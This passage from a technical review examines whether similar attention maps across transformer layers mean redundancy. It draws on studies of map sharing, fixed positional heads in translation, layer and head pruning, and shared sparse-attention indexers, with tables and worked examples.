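In *Prism Attention*, Tian and colleagues found that most of a layer's top 128 tokens were among the top 512 of an earlier layer, even when they were outside that layer's top 128. In an 8,000-token text, a random token would have only about a 6% chance of being among those 512. Later layers therefore mostly reorder tokens that earlier layers had already ranked fairly high. The same pattern appeared in two other models, at text lengths from 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, and in summarisation and question answering, though the amount of change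 varied with the task.

### What remains without the sink

A sink hardly changes the top-token overlap, because it is only one token among hundreds, but it can dominate the coverage. Suppose one layer gives five tokens weights of 0.90, 0.04, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, and another layer's top two tokens are the first and last of these. Coverage is then (0.90 + 0.01) / (0.90 + 0.04), or 97%. If we remove the first token and compare only each layer's next-highest token, coverage is 0.01 / 0.04, or 25%.

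In a real model, Zan and colleagues found that the first few tokens and a window of recent ones together received about 83% of the attention, averaged over all layers. Their method always keeps the first 16 tokens and the latest 1,024. Selecting such fixed positions in every layer would therefore cover most of the attention on average, without any information from a neighbouring layer.

If a neighbouring layer's top tokens include all of these positions, the positions account for 83 of the 93 percentage points of coverage. The other 10 points come from the rest of the text, which receives 17% of the attention. The neighbouring layer's selection would cover about 60% of that remaining attention, and more if it leaves out some of the fixed positions. With a selection of 2,048 tokens, choosing the other thousand or so at random would cover only about 16% of the remaining attention. Neighbouring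 layers in this model therefore seem to have more top tokens in common than the sink and the most recent tokens, but they are much less similar than a coverage of 93% suggests.

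## Does similarity between layers mean that some attention is redundant?

Similar attention maps in neighbouring layers suggest that a model repeats some of its work, and several teams have used this similarity to make models faster. But a map shows only where a layer takes information from, so two layers can apply the same map to different value vectors and produce different outputs. To find out whether a layer's attention is redundant, researchers have to change it and measure the effect.

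In the example "the cat sleeps", the weights 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24 and the value vectors (1, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1) gave the output (0.33, 1.58). Suppose the next layer has the same weights, but its value vectors are (0, 1), (3, 0) and (0, −1). Its output is then (2.01, −0.15). Deleting this layer would lose that output, but the model could calculate the weights once and use them in both layers without changing either output. Identical weights therefore show only that the model didn't need to calculate them twice.

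An attention map unlike any other layer's also doesn't show that the layer is needed, because later layers may make little use of what it adds.

### Sharing one map among several layers

Xiao and colleagues used the similarity they had found in translation models to speed up the decoder. They computed attention weights in one layer, reused them in the layers above it, and retrained the model with this sharing built in. In cross-attention, they also reused the weighted sum, because every decoder layer draws on the same encoder output.

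Sharing attention across layers made translation 32% faster over ten tasks and hardly changed average BLEU, which went from 27.37 to 27.31. In one English–German model, all six decoder layers shared one self-attention map, and the layers in each half of the decoder shared one cross-attention result. This model scored 27.58 BLEU, compared with 27.52 for the ordinary model. Cross-attention could be shared among fewer layers before quality dropped. Lowering its similarity threshold from 0.5 to 0.4, which let more layers share, reduced BLEU from 27.69 to 26.89. Sharing maps in the encoder didn't reduce quality but saved only 2% of the time, because most of the computation happens in the decoder.

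These results show that a translation model can learn to work without separate maps. But retraining let the value matrices and feed-forward blocks adapt to the shared maps, so the original model may still have used its separate ones.

Without retraining LLaMA3-8B or LLaMA2-7B, Mu and colleagues took pairs of neighbouring layers and replaced the later layer's attention with either the earlier layer's map or a uniform one. Performance could collapse in shallow layers even with the earlier layer's map, while uniform attention made little difference in deep layers.

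How many layers needed accurate attention depended on the task. To keep 90% of its performance, a model needed accurate attention maps only in its shallow layers for PIQA, in the first half of the network for MMLU, and in most of the network for GSM8K. Mu and colleagues also rank PIQA as the easiest of the three tasks and GSM8K as the hardest.

They suggest that deep layers tolerate wrong maps partly because the vectors passed between layers grow with depth, so a late layer can hardly change them. If so, these maps are dispensable because the layer has little influence, not because they resemble neighbouring maps. A uniform map usually looks very different from the one it replaces.

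The changes that broke the shallow layers were probably not the small deviations that Mu and colleagues describe. They passed each attention map to the head with the same number in another layer, and heads paired this way diverged by about 0.2 on average. A head could receive a map that suited a different head, so part of the damage may come from the order of the heads.

Their remedy, LISA, therefore has two parts. First, a small network rearranges and blends the earlier layer's heads to suit the current layer. Then a correction adds what the earlier layer's scores lack, using queries and keys about a sixth of the usual size. They trained only these new parts, on 4.2 billion tokens. The table compares LISA with direct sharing in LLaMA3-8B. "Average kept" is the share of the original performance over 12 tests.

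| Layers changed, of 32 | Method | Average kept | MMLU | GSM8K | Gain in throughput |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 100% | 65.0 | 51.7 | – |
| 10 | Direct sharing | 90.3% | 60.4 | 26.2 | – |
| 17 | Direct sharing | 50.8% | 24.0 | 1.7 | – |
| 17 | LISA | 97.0% | 61.2 | 45.9 | 10.1% |
| 21 | Direct sharing | 35.2% | 0.0 | 2.7 | – |
| 21 | LISA | 93.2% | 59.5 | 39.3 | 14.2% |
| 27 | LISA | 89.3% | 50.6 | 31.8 | 19.5% |

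The losses were uneven across tasks, which the averages don't show. Direct sharing in the ten most tolerant layers kept 90% of the average performance but halved the mathematics score. With LISA in 27 layers, the model kept 89% of its average performance but only 61% of its GSM8K score.

A shorter training run with 21 changed layers shows what each part of LISA contributes. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions about short texts, the original model scored 67.4 and direct sharing scored 0.1. Rearranging the heads raised the score to 50.3, and adding the correction raised it to 63.0. With the correction alone, the score was 0. On GSM8K, rearranging the heads recovered only 8.0 of the original 51.7 points, and both parts together recovered 26.8.

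Much of the failure of direct sharing on CoQA therefore came from mismatched heads. Solving the mathematics problems required something that the earlier layer's maps didn't contain, even when the heads were matched correctly. LISA's good results also don't show that layers can simply share maps, since every LISA layer still computes small queries and keys of its own.

Mu and colleagues also trained a small 12-layer model from scratch in which eight layers reuse attention maps from earlier layers, and they call the result lossless. But the ordinary model scored close to chance on several of the tests, including HellaSwag, which left little room for a loss to show. HellaSwag has four possible answers per question, so guessing would score 25%. The ordinary model scored 29.0% and the sharing model 27.7%.

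### Replacing learned maps with fixed ones

Researchers can use fixed attention maps to test whether a model needs to compute attention weights from a text's content. In 2020, two teams trained translation models in which many heads attended by position alone.

*Fixed Encoder Self-Attention Patterns in Transformer-Based Machine Translation* (Raganato, Scherrer and Tiedemann, 2020) changed only the encoder. In each layer, seven of the eight heads used a fixed attention pattern. Three put all their weight on the current, previous or next token. The other four spread their weight over several tokens, such as all those further to the left. The eighth head learned its weights as usual, except in one version where it always attended to the last token. The table gives BLEU scores.

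| Translation | Training sentences | 8 learned heads | 7 fixed, 1 learned | 8 fixed heads | 1 learned head only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese to English | 133,000 | 26.15 | 29.16 | 28.97 | 25.03 |
| English to Vietnamese | 133,000 | 29.85 | 31.05 | 31.45 | 28.67 |
| German to English | 2.9 million | 30.99 | 30.61 | 30.56 | 30.17 |
| English to German | 2.9 million | 25.02 | 24.63 | 24.64 | 23.87 |
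| German to English | 11.5 million | 34.10 | 33.50 | – | 32.91 |
| English to German | 11.5 million | 26.75 | 26.52 | – | 26.26 |

With little training data, the fixed patterns performed better than learned ones, presumably because the model didn't have to learn from few examples that neighbouring words matter. With more data, they performed slightly worse. The low scores with a single learned head show that the fixed heads contributed to performance.

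The decoder could partly compensate for the encoder's limitations. With one decoder layer instead of six, using seven fixed heads lowered the German–English score from 29.31 to 28.61, a statistically significant loss.

Raganato and colleagues also switched off the learned head in models that they had trained with it. With six decoder layers, this lowered BLEU by 0.58 into German and 0.78 into English, and it made the German–English model worse at choosing the right sense of an ambiguous word. Yet models trained without a learned head translated about as well as those that kept theirs. Calling a head redundant can therefore mean that a trained model does not need it or that a model trained without it would do as well, and an experiment with retraining tests only the second.

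*Hard-Coded Gaussian Attention for Neural Machine Translation* (You, Sun and Iyyer, 2020) extended the idea to the decoder and to cross-attention. Each fixed head spreads its weight in a bell curve around the current token or one of its neighbours. A head centred on the current token gives it a weight of 0.40, each neighbour 0.24 and each token two positions away 0.054. In cross-attention, where the two texts differ in length, each head centres its curve on the corresponding position in the source, scaled by the average ratio of sentence lengths.

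| Translation from English | Training sentences | All attention learned | Self-attention fixed | Self-attention and cross-attention fixed | Self-attention fixed, one learned cross-attention head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German, small dataset | 197,000 | 30.0 | 30.3 | 21.1 | 28.2 |
| Japanese | 223,000 | 20.9 | 20.7 | 10.6 | 18.5 |
| Romanian | 612,000 | 33.0 | 32.9 | 25.5 | 30.4 |
| German, large dataset | 4.5 million | 26.8 | 26.3 | 21.7 | 23.5 |
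| French | 10.5 million | 40.3 | 39.1 | 35.6 | 37.1 |

Fixing self-attention in both the encoder and the decoder lowered scores only slightly, though the drop reached 1.2 points on the largest dataset. Also fixing cross-attention lowered scores by another 3.5 to 10.1 points. A single learned cross-attention head in the last decoder layer recovered much of that loss on the smaller datasets and less on the two largest.

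Neighbouring decoder layers can share the result of cross-attention, as Xiao and colleagues showed, but a rule based on position can't replace it. This makes sense for translation, because word order differs between languages. A decoder has to find the right source word wherever it appears, but it doesn't have to find it again in every layer.

For self-attention, the model needed some mixing of nearby tokens, but the exact weights mattered much less. When You and colleagues removed self-attention from the Romanian model, BLEU fell from 33.0 to 27.0. They suspected that the feed-forward blocks compensate for fixed attention, and tested this by removing those blocks from models with four encoder and four decoder layers. The model with fixed self-attention lost 3.2 points, compared with 1.8 for the model with learned attention.

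Some losses also don't show up in BLEU scores. On a test of whether a model prefers a correct German translation to one with a missing "nicht" ("not"), accuracy was 94.0% with learned attention, 91.4% with fixed self-attention and 83.2% with all attention fixed. The models with fixed attention also fell further behind in subject-verb agreement as the distance between subject and verb grew. An attention map that seems replaceable on average may still be needed for the few sentences that depend on distant words.

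### Removing heads and layers

Earlier work removed heads from translation models after training. According to You et al., Voita et al. (2019) pruned many encoder self-attention heads without lowering BLEU, while Michel et al. (2019) found that removing certain cross-attention heads could lower it substantially. This difference between self-attention and cross-attention matches the results with fixed attention maps.

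Later studies removed larger parts of language models. *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (Zhang, Caesar and colleagues, 2026) cites several that found most of the removable computation in the middle and late layers, including work by He and others (2024) on dropping attention layers. This agrees with Mu and colleagues' finding that deep layers tolerate inaccurate attention.

Zhang and colleagues found a different pattern in three vision Transformers that reconstruct camera positions and three-dimensional scenes from several images. They deleted each of the 3,018 possible runs of consecutive layers and measured how much accuracy fell. Most of the removable layers were early, with a smaller group near the end. After fitting simple linear corrections on 100 scenes, they could remove up to 44% of the layers in the part of the model that combines the images and keep accuracy comparable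 to the intact model's.

Deleting a layer removes its feed-forward block along with its attention, so this experiment can't show which of the two was redundant. The result is still evidence against a general rule that deep layers are the dispensable ones.

Today, developers more often build models with less full attention from the start than remove it afterwards. In *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026), Tan, Shen and colleagues surveyed model releases up to September 2026. Of the 27 releases from 2026 whose design they could classify, 17 combined different kinds of attention or memory, compared with 9 of 25 in 2024 and 2025. In Qwen3.8-27B, for example, only one layer in four has full attention. The other three keep a fixed-size summary that they update with each token. In MiMo-V2.6-Pro, 60 of 70 layers attend only to a window of recent tokens.

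These designs suggest that a strong model doesn't need full attention in every layer. But all 11 leading open-weight models in the survey kept some form of attention to individual earlier tokens, so the designs aren't evidence that a strong model can do without it. Tan and colleagues also caution that a model's ranking doesn't show how good its attention design is, because the ranking depends on size, training and many other factors.

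### One token selector for several layers

Layers in some current models share something less specific than an attention map. In DeepSeek Sparse Attention, each layer has a small scoring network called an indexer. For every query, the indexer scores all earlier tokens and selects 2,048, and the layer computes ordinary attention weights over only those. In a very long text, the indexers become a large part of the computation because each one still has to score every token.

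Bai, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *IndexCache*, removed most of the indexers. A layer without an indexer reuses the tokens selected by the nearest earlier layer that has one, but still computes its own queries and attention weights. Before the removal, neighbouring layers already shared 70–100% of their selected tokens.

Sharing a selection constrains layers much less than sharing an attention map, because each layer can still weight the selected tokens differently. Suppose two layers both select tokens A, B and C, but one gives them weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 while the other gives them 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between their weights is 0.45 bit.

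Bai and colleagues tested the method on a 30-billion-parameter model with 47 layers. They first removed indexers at regular intervals. They then tried a search that removed one indexer at a time, always choosing the one whose removal least harmed the model's ability to predict text. Neither version involved retraining. The table shows average scores on five long-context tests and four tests of general ability and reasoning.

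| Share of indexers kept | Choice of layers | Long-context average | General and reasoning average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | – | 50.2 | 74.6 |
| 1/2 | regular intervals | 47.4 | 74.3 |
| 1/2 | search | 50.3 | 74.4 |
| 1/4 | regular intervals | 43.0 | 73.8 |
| 1/4 | search | 49.9 | 74.9 |
| 1/8 | regular intervals | 35.3 | 70.0 |
| 1/8 | search | 46.1 | 73.7 |

With a quarter of the indexers, the model processed a 200,000-token prompt in 10.7 seconds instead of 19.5, then generated 86 tokens per second instead of 58. On GLM-5, Z.ai's 744-billion-parameter model, keeping a quarter of the indexers, chosen by search, lowered the average long-context score only from 78.4 to 78.0. Processing and generation were at least 1.3 times as fast for texts of more than 100,000 tokens.

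Bai and colleagues also trained indexers to serve several layers at once. An indexer learns by bringing its own distribution q closer to the attention distribution p of its layer, averaged over heads. The training loss is the divergence KL(p ‖ q). For an indexer that serves m layers, they averaged the divergences from all m attention distributions. The indexer can change only q, and the part of the loss that contains q is

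−(1/m) Σᵢ Σₜ pᵢ(t) log q(t) = −Σₜ p̄(t) log q(t)

where i runs over the layers, t over the tokens, and p̄ is the average of the layers' distributions. The indexer therefore learns to predict the average attention of the layers it serves.

Selecting tokens by their average weight could miss one that matters to only one head, but selecting 2,048 tokens makes this less likely. If four layers have 32 heads each, and one head gives a token a weight of 0.8 while the others give it zero, its average weight is 0.8 / 128, or about 0.006. At most 160 tokens can have an average weight that high, since the weights sum to one, so an accurate indexer would select it.

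After this training, the model with half of its indexers, spaced at regular intervals, scored 51.6 on the long-context tests, and the one with a quarter scored 50.6. A model trained the same way with all its indexers scored 51.0. When each indexer learned only from its own layer, the model with half of its indexers scored 49.8.

Z.ai has since adopted the method. According to the survey by Tan and colleagues, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 use one indexer for every four sparse-attention layers. Some layers of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash also reuse the keys and values of an earlier layer, though each layer computes its own queries. The two LongCat models in the survey that use sparse attention also reuse selections. Sharing between layers is still uncommon. Only five of the 27 classifiable releases from 2026 use any form of it, and none of the earlier ones do.

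### Redundant for which task, and by which measure?

How much redundancy researchers find depends on the tasks they test. When Bai and colleagues kept only a quarter of the indexers, at regular intervals, the general and reasoning average fell by less than one point, but the long-context average fell by more than seven. With only the general and reasoning tests, they would have concluded that three quarters of the indexers were redundant, regardless of which ones were kept.

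The choice of calibration, meaning the data and objective used to decide which parts to remove, may matter too. Bai and colleagues found that their search's ranking of the layers was stable across different sets of calibration texts, and they consider the ranking a property of the model. According to Zhang and colleagues, Kim and others (2026) found that which layers can be removed from a language model can change substantially with the calibration objective. The two findings are compatible because Bai and colleagues changed the texts but always used the same objective, the loss in predicting text.

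The ranking also no longer mattered after Bai and colleagues retrained the model. With half of the indexers kept at regular intervals, the model scored 51.6 on the long-context tests, compared with 50.6 when they were kept in the pattern found by the search. Which indexers a model can do without therefore depends partly on how it was trained.

A layer may also contain both redundant heads and heads that the model needs. In *HydraHead*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much each head contributed to the correct answer when a model had to retrieve a fact from a long text. Within a layer, a few heads contributed a lot and many contributed almost nothing, even though the outputs of neighbouring layers were similar. In a model based on Qwen3-1.7B, they kept full attention only for the heads that retrieval depended on and gave the rest a recurrent mechanism that needs less compute. With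 seven recurrent heads for every full-attention head, the model matched the long-context performance of a design with three recurrent layers for every full-attention layer.

The heads that mattered for retrieval were mostly in the deeper layers, where Mu and colleagues found that even uniform attention did little harm. The two studies used different models and different tasks. PIQA, MMLU and GSM8K do not require a model to find one fact in a very long text, so scores on them could easily fail to reflect the damage that uniform attention would do to a retrieval head. The method in *HydraHead* may also favour late heads somewhat, if it counts only a head's direct contribution to the output and not its effect through later layers.

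### Similar hidden states are a different matter

Many studies of redundancy compare hidden states, the vectors that pass from one layer to the next, rather than attention maps. If a layer's output is almost the same as its input, the layer seems to do little. Similar attention maps mean that two layers take information from the same positions, regardless of how much each layer changes the hidden states. A head that puts nearly all its weight on an attention sink can leave the hidden states almost unchanged even if its map differs from its neighbour's.

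Similar hidden states can be a useful sign of redundancy. In one of the three vision models that Zhang and colleagues studied, the cosine similarity between the states before and after a run of layers predicted the damage from deleting that run, with a correlation above 0.90. But the measure can fail badly when one component is much larger than the rest. The states (100, 1, 0) and (100, 0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.9999, but without the first component their similarity is 0.

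Conzelmann, Catalan-Tatjer and Liu (2026), in *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models*, found that the early layers of LLaDA-8B had almost identical hidden states, in some cases over more than 15 layers. Much of the similarity came from one extremely large component. When they removed it, accuracy on a small set of GSM8K problems fell from 83% to 0%, and the model kept repeating the same word. Removing the largest component from Llama-3.1-8B, an ordinary decoder, lowered its accuracy by only four points.

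Still, the similarity was partly informative. LLaDA-8B's early layers remained more alike than Llama's even without the large component. When Conzelmann and colleagues set half of each model's weights to zero, LLaDA-8B did better if they removed more from the early layers than from the late ones, while Llama did worse. So LLaDA-8B's early layers contained many weights that the model could lose, along with one component that it needed. The average similarity of the states can't distinguish that component from the weights the model could lose.

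### What a replaceable map can explain

If a trained model gives the same answer when one layer's attention is made uniform, that layer's original attention map explains little about the answer. A heatmap from a deep layer of LLaMA3-8B might highlight one word, but the model does about as well on PIQA when that layer attends equally to every word. The heatmap still correctly shows where the layer took information from, but it does not show that the answer depended on that information.

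There are two reasons not to conclude more from this. A benchmark score is an average, so it can stay the same while some answers change, and the attention map may have mattered for those answers. Mu and colleagues also changed only neighbouring layers in each test, so the layers they left unchanged may have supplied the same information.

The translation models with fixed attention are even weaker evidence that the attention maps in ordinary models are redundant, because ordinary models may still have used the maps they learned.

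Sharing a map between layers is also different from making it uniform. Even if a layer works equally well with the map of the layer below, the model may still depend on the weights in that map, which then describe two layers instead of one.

In a model like GLM-5.2, it is fairly firm that if the indexer leaves a word out for a given query, that query gives the word a weight of exactly zero in every layer that shares the indexer's selection. The word can still influence the prediction through other tokens because of context mixing.
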